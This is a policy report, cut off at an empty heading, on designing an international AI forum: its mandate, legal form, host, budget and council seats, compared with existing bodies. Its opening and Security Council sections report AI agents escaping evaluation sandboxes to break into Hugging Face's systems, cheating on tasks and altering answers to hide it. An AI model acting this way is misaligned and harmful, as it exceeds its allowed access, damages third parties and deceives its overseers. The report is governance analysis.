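# Designing an international AI forum with a council of states, technical working groups and an incident cell

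## What the forum is and which bodies already exist

An international AI forum is a proposed body through which governments would agree on how to test advanced AI systems, what to do when a test gives a worrying result, and how to warn one another when something goes wrong. The three-tier design combines ideas that company executives, scientists and governments put forward separately in 2026, and it borrows from older bodies in finance, aviation and nuclear energy.

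The top tier is a council of states, made up of principals (heads of government or ministers who can commit their countries). Two members chair it jointly, one from the Global North (richer industrialised states) and one from the Global South (developing states), though people dispute where the boundary runs. The middle tier consists of standing working groups of technical experts, each of which writes tests and thresholds for one kind of risk. These groups cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, elections, and labour. The third tier is the incident cell, a small permanent team that receives reports of AI incidents, assesses them and passes them on. A permanent secretariat serves all three tiers.

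An incident in July 2026 gives an idea of how the tiers would share the work. During an internal evaluation, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks autonomously) escaped their sandboxes, the sealed computing environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The technology journalist Stanciuc reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026) that the intrusion lasted five days and that Hugging Face logged roughly 17,600 separate steps by the agents when it reconstructed the intrusion.

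If the forum had existed, the incident cell would have taken the first report, ranked the event by severity and warned the states whose developers were running similar evaluations. The cyber working group would then have studied the record of the attack and checked whether any agreed test measured a model's ability to break out of a sandbox. If none did, the group would have written one and set a threshold for it. For example, if a model escaped in more than one trial in a hundred (an invented figure), developers could test it only on machines with no internet connection. The council would have adopted the threshold, and each member would have had an obligation to the others to make its developers follow it. Later reports to the cell would have shown whether the rule was working.

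In this report, a frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. A test is a specified procedure that measures what a model can do or what effect it has. A threshold is a test result, or an observed level of harm, at which an agreed action must be taken. Tests for weapons risks often measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a harmful task with a model than with other tools alone.

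An incident is an event in which an AI system causes serious harm or escapes its intended limits, so the July break-in counts regardless of how much damage it did. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not, such as when engineers stop an agent that is probing its sandbox for weaknesses. A severity scale is a numbered ranking of incidents that determines how fast and how widely states and companies must report them. A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, whatever its official name. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In international organisations, a constituency is a bloc of states that shares seats or votes in a governing body, and peer review is a process in which members examine another member's compliance and publish the result.

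### Where the idea comes from

The recent push for a forum began at a lunch during the summit of the G7, a group of seven large industrialised democracies, in Évian-les-Bains, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026. The French hosts had invited the heads of leading AI companies to join the G7 leaders, which was unprecedented. According to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke first among the company heads and suggested an international forum, possibly under American leadership, that would set global standards for advanced models. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told reporters afterwards that the countries and companies in the room were "coalescing" around the idea. He described the forum as a space for "the different democratic countries", which is a much narrower membership than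 a council with a co-chair from the Global South implies.

Lehane also hoped that common standards would secure continued access to frontier models. Access was a pressing matter in mid-June because, a week before the lunch, the Trump administration had shut off foreign access to two models from the AI company Anthropic, Mythos and Fable, on security grounds. For the other governments present, a forum could make the supply of the technology more predictable and give them some control over its dangers.

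An OpenAI official said that Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, likened the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which G20 leaders created after the 2008 financial crisis and Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. The board has no treaty powers, and its members write its standards into their own rules. The comparison is one reason for the council of states, because a forum like the board would need officials who can change policy at home and who meet regularly for that purpose.

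Altman set out the proposal in the *Financial Times* on 1 July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that the forum would establish accepted standards, provide "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks", and make the technology available to the countries and companies that take part and follow the rules. Its members would include government representatives and independent technical experts. Altman wrote that the forum could also act as a check on AI companies and on the commercial pressure to race ahead unsafely. He cited as models the rules for aviation safety, international financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which was founded in 1957 while the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their arsenals.

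The standards and the analysis correspond to the working groups of the three-tier design. The offer of access is an incentive to join, but it also gives whoever controls the models considerable power over everyone else, so American leadership matters here. In *America First*, Wright (2026) read "US-led" partly as a way to make global cooperation palatable to President Trump. The three-tier design keeps the functions but replaces the single leader with a shared chair.

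Both reports raised the same difficulty with Altman's precedents, which is that inspectors can walk around an aircraft or an enrichment plant, but outsiders can barely see into the data centres where companies train frontier models. This is a real obstacle, but it affects limits on training much more than common tests for models that companies submit or release. A safety institute with access to a finished model can run an agreed test on it and another institute can repeat the test, but neither can test a model whose existence the developer has kept secret. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for a more prescriptive approach than Altman's forum, closer to how the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. SiliconANGLE noted a Brookings Institution argument that the G7 should accept the industry's offer only if the resulting agreement is enforceable.

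On 9 September, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI wanted to work with Congress on mandatory national safety regulation based on what models can do. On 15 September, the company disclosed that it was working with other large developers on their own standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) described this as a self-regulatory organisation modelled on the American one that oversees brokers and investment firms. Such a body could write tests quickly, since the developers know their models best, but it would not include states and could not bind a company that stayed out.

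OpenAI published the international part on 21 September in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. It proposes a mechanism for fitting together national and international standards for frontier models, and common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents. It ends by arguing that the United States should lead. *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways* (Curi, 2026) gives more detail. Safety institutes around the world would help set the standards, working through CAISI. Countries would share a way of classifying incidents and of tracking, reporting and responding to alignment problems, in which a model pursues something other than what its developers intended. An OpenAI official told Curi that the aim was to cover incidents in tests before release as well as those in the real world. The July break-in began inside a test, so a scheme limited to released products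 might have missed it.

OpenAI would have the world's institutes coordinate through CAISI, an awkward choice of hub because its place in the US government's own scheme is unclear. CAISI has evaluation agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 on frontier models put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency in the lead, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) explain in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing. The order left CAISI's parent agency with a consultative role. The order also relies on developers to volunteer up to 30 days of access before release.

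### What the existing bodies do

Of the existing bodies, the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance has the membership closest to the council's. The General Assembly created it, and its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was the first international AI forum to include all 193 member states together with companies, researchers and civil society. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired it, which sets a recent precedent for pairing a developing country with an industrialised one.

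The Dialogue has produced little relative to its attendance. The two ambassadors published an 18-page summary on 8 September, and their successors are to work towards common understandings at a second session in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The General Assembly has not yet provided for any later sessions. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) attributes the limited output to the forum's universality, because including everyone gives the process legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on more than the lowest common denominator.

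The consultations before the Geneva session drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help with infrastructure, skills and institutions. Most other groups put safety first. The council's members would come from those governments, but all three tiers of the design deal with risk. The design therefore currently has little to offer a minister whose first concern is their country's lack of computing power.

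The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does part of what the working groups would do. Its 40 members come from all five UN regions, and its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The subjects of its first report, which include security, economic effects, and information and democracy, cover those of all four proposed working groups. However, the panel provides only evidence. Bengio and Ressa deliberately made no policy recommendations, arguing that these would politicise the panel's work. That reasoning would also rule out recommending thresholds, since they are a form of policy.

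This is in tension with the report's own argument that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. One answer is to agree beforehand which results will trigger which actions, but the panel has declined to do this. Its yearly schedule is another limit. The report found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, so each report can be two or three doublings out of date by the time the next one appears.

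The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science works on testing. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten founding members that included the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, but not China. The institutes compare methods and have run joint exercises in which several of them test the same model to see whether their results agree. This is the technical half of a working group's job, so the network is the obvious place to recruit from. It has no authority to tell governments or developers what they must do when a model does badly. Its focus on measuring models is also more useful for cyberattacks and weapons than for employment, because much of the evidence on employment comes from labour markets.

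The G7 and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, run the Hiroshima AI Process, under which developers write their own reports on how they manage risk. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, for instance, one company says it assesses risks with "structured scorecards" at various stages of development, but readers cannot compare the scorecards with a competitor's or learn what score would stop a release. The G7 updated the framework in May 2026. The leaders' texts from Évian a month later did not mention it, though the leaders did talk about sharing information on incidents. The OECD also maintains a public monitor of AI incidents as a research tool. It compiles the monitor largely from news coverage, so incidents usually appear there only after the press has reported them.

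China has built its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025, and on 16 July 2026, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. Ten African and twelve Asian countries signed, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Unlike the Dialogue and the Hiroshima process, it is an intergovernmental organisation with a founding agreement and a seat. Its stated purpose, to promote cooperation and global governance in AI, is too general to show whether it will write tests or handle incidents. Brazil had also been a guest of the G7 at Évian the month before it signed, so at least some states do not see the two camps as exclusive.

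Another new body, the AI for Good Global Commission, resembles the council on paper. The president of Rwanda, the head of Salesforce and the UN's telecommunications agency launched it on 2 July. Its members, about 44 in all, include heads of state from countries such as Nigeria, Singapore and Estonia, as well as the chiefs of technology companies. The commission's priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. Its membership suggests that leaders from the Global South will lend their names to an AI body when the subject is access.

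| Body | Binding decisions by states (council) | Tests and thresholds (working groups) | Incident reports (incident cell) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 states attend; output is a summary | None | None |
| UN Scientific Panel | None, by choice | Gathers evidence; sets no thresholds | None |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | None | Develops and compares tests; sets no binding thresholds | None |
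| G7 and OECD | Leaders' declarations, not binding | Companies describe their own practices | Public monitor based on news reports |
| World AI Cooperation Organisation | 29 founding signatories; powers untried | Open; stated aims are general | Open; stated aims are general |

The last column has the fewest entries. Its subject was also the only one on which every outside speaker asked for action when the UN Security Council discussed AI in September.

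### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* lists repeated Security Council debates and statements on AI, and an informal dialogue as recently as 2 September. The meeting France convened on 23 September, during the General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders, was the Council's first to deal specifically with the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, addressed the fifteen members.

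Bengio spoke first and began with the events of the summer. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he called for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared mechanism for reporting incidents, and international agreements to promote technical methods that make AI safe by design. Stanciuc's *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI* (2026) reports that he also asked for governments to license frontier AI, with nuclear power as the comparison. Licensing goes well beyond a forum that agrees on tests, because it sets a threshold backed by a national regulator that can refuse permission. The American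 executive order of June expressly rules out any mandatory licensing.

Altman asked for common standards for measuring what models can do, assessing their risks and maintaining human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and check compliance. He also asked for rapid systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could share information about new vulnerabilities. He said the standards should not entrench the current leaders and should work for developers of both open and closed models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, also reports the claim that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, whether 10% or 0.1%, and that companies should not train models without a strong case that the models will stay under human control. A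 working group would struggle to apply the first requirement, because no test can show that a risk is zero. The second is more workable, provided the group can specify what evidence makes a case strong.

Amodei's requests were the most orderly and the closest to the three tiers. He asked first for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, which a council would make. Second, he asked for systems that let states evaluate frontier models and verify one another's commitments. Third, he asked for global standards for testing models for both misuse and loss of control, combined with a system for reporting incidents that matter to global security. His list does not include elections or labour. The working groups on those two subjects are based on concerns that the UN panel and others have documented, and putting them in the same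 body as weapons and cyberattacks needs a separate justification.

Delangue, whose company had been the victim in July, wanted companies to be required to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. This is hard to reconcile with Altman's secure channels. Publishing a full trace lets every defender learn from an attack, but it may also teach attackers something. Sharing it over a secure channel protects the details but excludes anyone not on the channel. An incident cell would have to choose between the two approaches or decide case by case who sees what.

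The member states disagreed more than the speakers did. BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reported that twenty countries, including Canada, had called for stronger oversight that week. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reported that at the meeting the United States rejected international controls and China called for shared global governance. Yet only days earlier, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng had discussed a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that amounted to a national security risk.

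## Choosing the mandate, the legal form, the host and the budget

The United States rejected international controls at the Security Council, but a government that rejects controls may still be willing to compare test results or exchange warnings. The founders would therefore have to decide early how much the forum should do. They could limit it to exchanging information, let it set standards that members carry out at home, or let it make decisions that bind members. Fewer legal forms would be suitable for the stronger mandates.

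### Three possible mandates

In the invented example, the threshold for sandbox escapes is one trial in a hundred. Under an information mandate, safety institutes would tell one another how often the models they tested had escaped, and each government would decide for itself what to do. Almost any legal form allows this, even a series of summits, but someone has to be on duty between meetings to receive warnings.

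With a standards mandate, the council would adopt the one-in-a-hundred figure and members would promise to write it into their own rules. This mandate requires permanent staff and a founding document, but no treaty. With a binding mandate, a government that let its developers ignore the figure would break international law, and states normally accept such obligations only by treaty.

Binding rules are especially difficult in AI because thresholds will go out of date faster than parliaments can ratify amendments. A treaty could avoid this by including only a duty to apply the council's current thresholds and leaving the figures to an annex that the council can change. This would be a lot to ask of governments, because they would be promising to follow rules they had not yet seen.

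Some researchers doubt that AI needs a central body. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) calls attempts to consolidate AI governance premature. It compares governance to the internet, where traffic can take another route when one hub fails, and argues that several bodies working on the same problem provide natural experiments. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also expects many overlapping institutions, but warns that bodies duplicate one another's work or leave gaps, governments become harder to hold to account, and a state that dislikes one body can turn to another or found a rival.

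The argument for a network is stronger for testing than for incidents. If four institutes test the same model in different ways, the differences in their results are informative. But an engineer who discovers at night that agents have escaped needs one place to report it. The forum could leave most testing to national institutes and concentrate on thresholds and incident reports.

### Four legal forms

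The usual objection to a treaty organisation is that it takes too long to set up. The Carnegie Endowment judged that binding conventions would be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term. China's World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) is a partial counterexample. China proposed it on 26 July 2025, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026), and its founders signed the agreement ten days short of a year later. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, reported that no country had formally announced its membership before the signing. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

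The agreement probably came together quickly because it requires little of its members. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law who reviewed it article by article, lists functions such as matching supply with demand, building capacity and coordinating technical standards. None of these requires a member to test a model or hold one back, and the agreement covers only civilian AI. China also did not need the United States or any EU country to consent to the text, since none of them signed. A forum with a CBRN working group should be wary of limiting itself to civilian AI, since that would exclude any model that a defence ministry trained for itself.

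After signing, enough states must also ratify the agreement before the organisation can exist. WAICO needs only three ratifications, and Magliveras worries that it could begin work with just three members. Its quorum is two-thirds, so two countries could then hold a valid meeting. If the founders require too many ratifications, however, the organisation may never start.

*Thresholds for entry into force of the Statute of the Advisory Centre*, from the UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL), contains a draft rule that deals with both dangers. It requires a minimum number of ratifications, possibly with a quota from each group of members, and a minimum total of contributions owed by those members. A treaty for the forum could require ten ratifications from the Global North, ten from the Global South and enough contributions to cover a year's budget.

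WAICO's members seek consensus and, failing that, decide by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, so no single state can block a decision once the organisation has more than a few members. A member can leave on a year's notice, which delays a departure but does not prevent it. In January 2026 the United States withdrew from dozens of international institutions, including the UN climate convention, according to the South China Morning Post's *How China can strengthen high seas treaty governance*.

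A UN resolution needs no ratification, but the UN still took longer than China to set up an AI body. Member states approved the Global Digital Compact, which called for a dialogue on AI, on 22 September 2024. The General Assembly settled the terms of the Global Dialogue on 26 August 2025, and the Geneva session opened more than 21 months after the compact was approved. The Assembly can decide by vote, so no single state has a veto, but its resolutions have weak legal force. Magliveras concluded that the UN's AI initiatives cannot produce hard law and noted that nobody there was discussing a treaty. The Security Council can bind all UN members, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States, can veto a decision.

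G20 leaders called for the Financial Stability Board on 2 April 2009, and its first charter dates from 25 September, less than six months later. The urgency of the financial crisis helped its founders, as did having an existing body to build on, the Financial Stability Forum of 1999.

Article 23 of the Financial Stability Board's current charter (2012) is a single sentence disclaiming any intention to create legal rights or obligations. Under Article 6, however, member jurisdictions make a political commitment to implement international financial standards and undergo peer review.

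The Financial Stability Board's plenary, in which all members meet, decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The board's charter has no procedure for leaving. This looseness has been useful. The *FSB Annual Financial Report* (2026) still lists Russia as a member but notes that the Russian authorities "have agreed not to participate" in meetings at present, so the board did not have to expel Russia or amend the charter.

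A charter without legal effect does not create an organisation that can sign contracts. So in January 2013 the board became a non-profit association under Swiss law, which gave it legal personality, meaning that it could have rights and duties of its own. A text reproduced by the McGuinness Institute (2020) calls this a gradual approach to becoming an institution.

An informal summit series is the easiest to start, because one host can send the invitations. Britain brought 28 participants together at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and summits in Seoul and Paris followed in 2024 and 2025. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) credited the Bletchley and Seoul summits with the first international declaration on the safety of advanced AI and with safety commitments from companies on several continents, including Chinese companies.

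But each host chose its own emphasis, and a series without permanent staff can easily lose records and know-how between summits. Velasco and colleagues recommended a small core team that stays on from one summit to the next. A summit series would also need such a team to run an incident cell.

| Form and example | Speed | Legal force | Leaving | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty organisation (WAICO) | Just under 12 months from proposal to signature, then ratification | Binds states that ratify, as far as the text goes | One year's notice | More than a third of those voting |
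| UN resolution (Global Dialogue) | Over 21 months from the compact to the first session | Recommendations only | No formal exit; a state can stay away | A majority in the Assembly, or a larger minority where the vote needs two-thirds |
| Charter without treaty force (Financial Stability Board) | Under 6 months from the leaders' call to the charter | None until members change their own rules | No set procedure; a member can stop attending | Any member |
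| Informal summits (Bletchley, Seoul, Paris) | Months, once a host volunteers | None | Decline the invitation | The host controls the agenda; a state can refuse to sign but cannot stop others |

A charter is the best legal form for the forum at the start. The United States and China both belong to the Financial Stability Board, and its charter required neither to ratify anything. Under a similar charter, the council could adopt its first tests without waiting for parliaments. The main weakness is that decisions would require consensus, so a member could block any threshold its own developers were likely to fail.

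A charter would also not give the incident cell's confidential reports legal protection. That protection would have to come from an agreement with the host country or from members' own laws. If the council later agreed on a narrow prohibition, such as Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, it could put that in a separate treaty without changing the charter.

### Three rival proposals

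*We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) proposes an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. Both authors worked on the UN's advisory body on AI. The agency would maintain a shared evidence base, support common standards for safety tests and incident reports, help governments build the capacity to regulate, and give states a trusted place to share information about frontier risks, but it would not license every model.

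They give four reasons for it. AI is developing faster than governments can legislate. National rules are diverging even though models are used across borders. Companies ask for trust while resisting outside scrutiny. Without deliberate governance, a few countries will capture most of the benefits.

Chesterman and Hall propose that a coalition of willing states, among them Britain, France, India, Singapore and Japan, start work without waiting for a universal treaty and build legitimacy over time. They call the United States and China indispensable in the long run but do not want them to hold up the start. Starting without them removes two possible vetoes, but it also leaves out the governments with the most authority over frontier developers. The coalition could write good tests and receive reports about incidents on its members' territory, but it would have much less influence over what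 happens inside an American or Chinese laboratory before release, which is where the July break-in began.

*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a paper for the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, divides the work into three layers. A narrow binding core would cover loss of control and the misuse of advanced AI for biological, cyber or military harm. Outside that core, states would cooperate voluntarily on evaluation methods, incident formats and documentation. Everything else, including rules on content and deployment, would stay national.

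The binding core would apply only to models whose training took at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations and whose capabilities went well beyond those of earlier models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk from 10²⁵ operations, so Stauffacher's core would cover far fewer models. He wants the figure reviewed regularly because computing power becomes a less reliable guide to capability as algorithms grow more efficient.

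Under this scheme, the forum's CBRN and cyber working groups would write rules for the binding core, while elections and labour would fall mostly under voluntary cooperation or national discretion. This division is sensible because governments disagree much more about political speech and employment than about engineered viruses. Stauffacher wants the UN's scientific panel to review the threshold, but the panel's co-chairs have declined to make policy recommendations, so that detail would need to change.

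Stauffacher argues for a binding international instrument. His main precedent is bank regulation after 2008, when governments agreed on shared standards for banks whose failure would endanger the global system and left other banking rules to each country. But the Financial Stability Board, one of the two bodies he credits with the agreement, cannot bind anyone. The precedent therefore supports a weaker conclusion, that states can single out the most dangerous cases and govern them together without a treaty.

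Stauffacher's argument about access is harder to answer. He cites a UN finding that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belong to none of the main AI governance initiatives. He doubts that such countries will accept limits on a technology they barely have unless they get something in return. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for restrictions, but many developing countries think the nuclear powers delivered too little.

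For AI, he suggests help with adapting open models, shared regional computing centres, and public funding for open models. The forum could not pay for any of this from an administrative budget, but its charter could commit members to a separate access programme funded by development banks.

The third proposal, *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, is older and cites sources from 2023. It comes from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank. The proposal rules out a treaty because ratification is difficult and many people distrust international institutions. Officials, companies and experts would meet under the G20 and agree on rules that national regulators could adopt independently. SCSP wanted to include China despite the risk of deadlock, because China might otherwise gather other states around alternative rules. That worry was reasonable, since WAICO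 had 37 signatories within about two weeks of its launch, although it is too early to say what rules WAICO will write.

Under SCSP's plan, companies above a computing threshold would be full voting members. States together would hold twice as many votes as the companies, divided according to how many qualifying companies each state had, with at least one vote per state. This reflects where the technology is, but it would give the United States and China most of the states' votes and leave a co-chair from the Global South with little voting power.

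None of the three plans requires a treaty before technical cooperation can begin. Even Stauffacher, who wants binding rules, would start work on common tests and incident formats immediately.

### The secretariat and its host

The Financial Stability Board operates with a secretariat of up to 40 people in Basel, at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. The BIS is almost the board's only donor, and contributed 14.9 million of the 15.2 million Swiss francs that the board recorded as spending in the year to March 2026. It also employs most of the staff and provides offices, computing and administration free of charge. The board has no assets.

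The board's agreement with the BIS runs for five years at a time, currently until January 2028, and either party can end it by giving a year's notice before a term expires. If the BIS did so, the board would have to replace 98% of its recorded funding, find new premises and arrange new employment contracts. The arrangement has been stable so far, partly because the BIS is a member of the board and works with the same central banks. The forum has no equivalent institution to host it, and a single government that hosted and funded the forum could threaten to give notice in order to influence thresholds.

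The choice of host also affects who works in the secretariat. The board's charter asks for geographic balance, yet 72% of its secretariat comes from Europe, 14% from the Americas, 14% from Asia and nobody from Africa. A forum with a similar staff would struggle to persuade African governments that the shared chair meant much. The forum could reserve posts for each region and pay for relocation, or put part of the secretariat in a city such as Nairobi.

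Velasco and colleagues note that an independent secretariat can shield a body from powerful members but may come under the influence of its host. The OECD has the staff and the experience, but China is not a member. Working through CAISI, as OpenAI suggests, would put an American agency at the centre, and Washington would have the same kind of objection to Shanghai, where WAICO has its seat. Geneva is the easiest compromise. It already has the UN's telecommunications agency and many diplomatic missions, and the forum could be an association under Swiss law, as the Financial Stability Board is.

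The secretariat's computers also need to be in a neutral location. Stauffacher describes how attacks on large data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict. The incident cell would need a copy of its reports on another continent, because if it kept them with one cloud provider in one country, it could lose them in the kind of crisis it was set up to handle.

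### Who pays

An international body can charge its members assessed contributions, which a formula fixes in advance, or rely on voluntary ones. Assessed contributions are more predictable and give donors less scope to attach conditions. WAICO will base its scale on that of the Universal Postal Union, which sorts countries into ten contribution classes, plus an extra one for the least developed. WAICO's council can also accept money from outside governments, companies and individuals, provided the gift does not distort the organisation's purposes. That condition is hard to enforce, because a donor can influence an organisation just by being hard to replace.

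SCSP would let companies pay a minority of the budget, in proportion to their market value. Even a minority share is risky for the forum, because its working groups would write the thresholds that determine whether those same companies may release their products. People would doubt the thresholds even if the money had no effect on them. If companies contribute at all, they should pay a compulsory fee for having a model tested, with the same terms for every company and no say over how the forum spends the money.

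Members can still withhold assessed contributions. The United States Studies Centre's *What is the future for the World Trade Organization?* reports that the United States withheld its WTO dues for about eight months before paying more than 25 million US dollars in October 2025. The forum would need a reserve to cover late payments and a limit on any one member's share of the budget.

### A rough budget for sixty staff

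The Financial Stability Board's accounts are a starting point for the budget. In the year to March 2026, the Board spent 13.8 million Swiss francs on an average of 38 staff, or about 363,000 francs each, including pensions and insurance. Travel and other expenses were 1.4 million francs, or about 37,000 per person. These are Swiss costs on a central bank's pay scale, so they are near the high end. The other figures below are assumptions.

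| Item | Basis | Million francs a year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 60 people at 363,000 francs | 21.8 |
| Staff travel and other expenses | 60 people at 37,000 francs | 2.2 |
| Offices, computing and administration | Assumed 50,000 francs per person | 3.0 |
| Secure communications and backup for the incident cell | Assumed | 2.0 |
| Test development and computing time | Assumed; national institutes run most tests at their own cost | 4.0 |
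| Travel for delegates from poorer countries | Assumed 200 trips at 5,000 francs | 1.0 |
| Contingency | 10% of the above | 3.4 |
| **Total** | | **37.4** |

The total is nearly two and a half times the Financial Stability Board's recorded spending, partly because the board pays no rent and runs no tests. Lower pay would make the largest difference. If staff cost 30% less in another city, the total would fall to about 30 million francs. The cost of testing is the least certain item. If the working groups had to run large evaluations themselves and spent 12 million francs instead of 4 million, the total would rise to about 46 million.

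Staff costs can also change for reasons unrelated to the work. The board's American staff owe US income tax, and the BIS reimburses them so that their take-home pay matches their colleagues'. These reimbursements cost 1.6 million francs in the latest year, up from about 450,000 the year before. Total spending has also risen since the year to March 2024, when it was just under 13 million francs (Financial Stability Board, 2025).

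With 40 members and an equal split, each would pay about 935,000 francs, which is little for a large economy but a lot for a small state that also has to send experts to meetings. A scale like the Postal Union's would shift most of the cost to richer members. If the charter limited any one member to 20%, the largest contributor would owe about 7.5 million francs. An eight-month delay in that payment, like the American one at the World Trade Organization, would leave a gap of 5 million francs, more than the contingency. The founding members could cover that gap with a one-off payment into a reserve of 5 million francs before the secretariat hires anyone.

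## Seats, co-chairs and votes in the council of states

A charter that requires consensus gives every member a veto, so the founders should include a fallback vote for when consensus fails. The effect of that vote depends on who holds the seats and who decides when discussion ends.

### How many seats, and who fills them

The nearest precedent for a council split evenly between North and South is the board of the Green Climate Fund, which pays for climate projects in developing countries. The fund's founding decision, reproduced in a database of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), gives the board 24 members, half from developed and half from developing countries. According to the fund's list of members, Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean each have three of the developing countries' twelve seats, while small island states, the least developed countries and a group of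 the remaining countries have one each.

The even split addresses a grievance that is also common in AI. The South Centre, a policy organisation of developing countries, complains that the many recent high-level AI events have marginalised many of those countries' priorities.

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), political scientists writing for an Oxford research group, suggested a larger council in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. The General Assembly would elect 40 states for three-year terms to oversee the UN's scientific panel. Each of the five UN regions would have three or four reserved seats, 15 to 20 in total, and the rest would be open to any state. The models for this design were the 36-state council of the International Civil Aviation Organization and the 35-state board of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

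This council would have approved the panel's experts, its annual report and possibly its budget. The General Assembly did not adopt the idea, and the panel's 40 members serve in their personal capacity. Forty states may be a sensible number for approving a yearly report, but it is a lot for negotiating a threshold line by line.

A council of 24 can also include more countries than it has seats. Each member of the Green Climate Fund's board has an alternate, who often comes from another country. In June 2026, for example, Gambia shared a seat with Nepal, and Canada shared one with Belgium. All twelve developing-country seats and five of the developed-country ones were shared, so 41 countries had a place on a board of 24. Alternates have no separate vote, but the board has to consult them on draft decisions. If the forum had 40 members, as in the budget above, 16 shared seats would be enough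 to include them all.

The Financial Stability Board's charter bases a country's number of seats on the size of its economy and financial markets. Countries outside the board take part through six regional groups, each co-chaired by a member and a non-member. The groups let non-members comment on the board's work but not vote on its decisions. The forum could use similar groups to consult states that have not joined, though these groups would be a poor substitute for seats.

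### Where China sits

An even split between developed and developing states requires the charter to assign each state to one group, and existing bodies classify states differently. South Korea sits on the developing side at the Green Climate Fund, as the alternate to Saudi Arabia. But in October 2026 it became co-chair of the UN Global Dialogue alongside Saint Kitts and Nevis. The Dialogue's rules require one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, so South Korea presumably counts as developed there.

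China holds one of the Asia-Pacific developing-country seats at the fund. It calls itself a developing country, and a fight over its status could use up the council's first year. But Chinese companies build some of the world's most capable models. When the council votes on a test for those models, China's position is closer to the United States' than to that of Gambia or Nepal, which have no frontier developers to regulate. China might then be speaking for other Southern members on a test that would constrain China itself.

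China could sit with the South, with a rule barring any state with a frontier developer from serving as co-chair for either side. This would be simpler than creating a third constituency for states with frontier developers. If every decision also needed a majority in that constituency, two or three governments could block anything, which is the problem the vote was meant to solve. The United States would probably dislike the co-chair rule, since Altman's original proposal had it leading the forum. In return, the United States and China could both have guaranteed places on a smaller executive committee.

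### Guaranteed seats for frontier states

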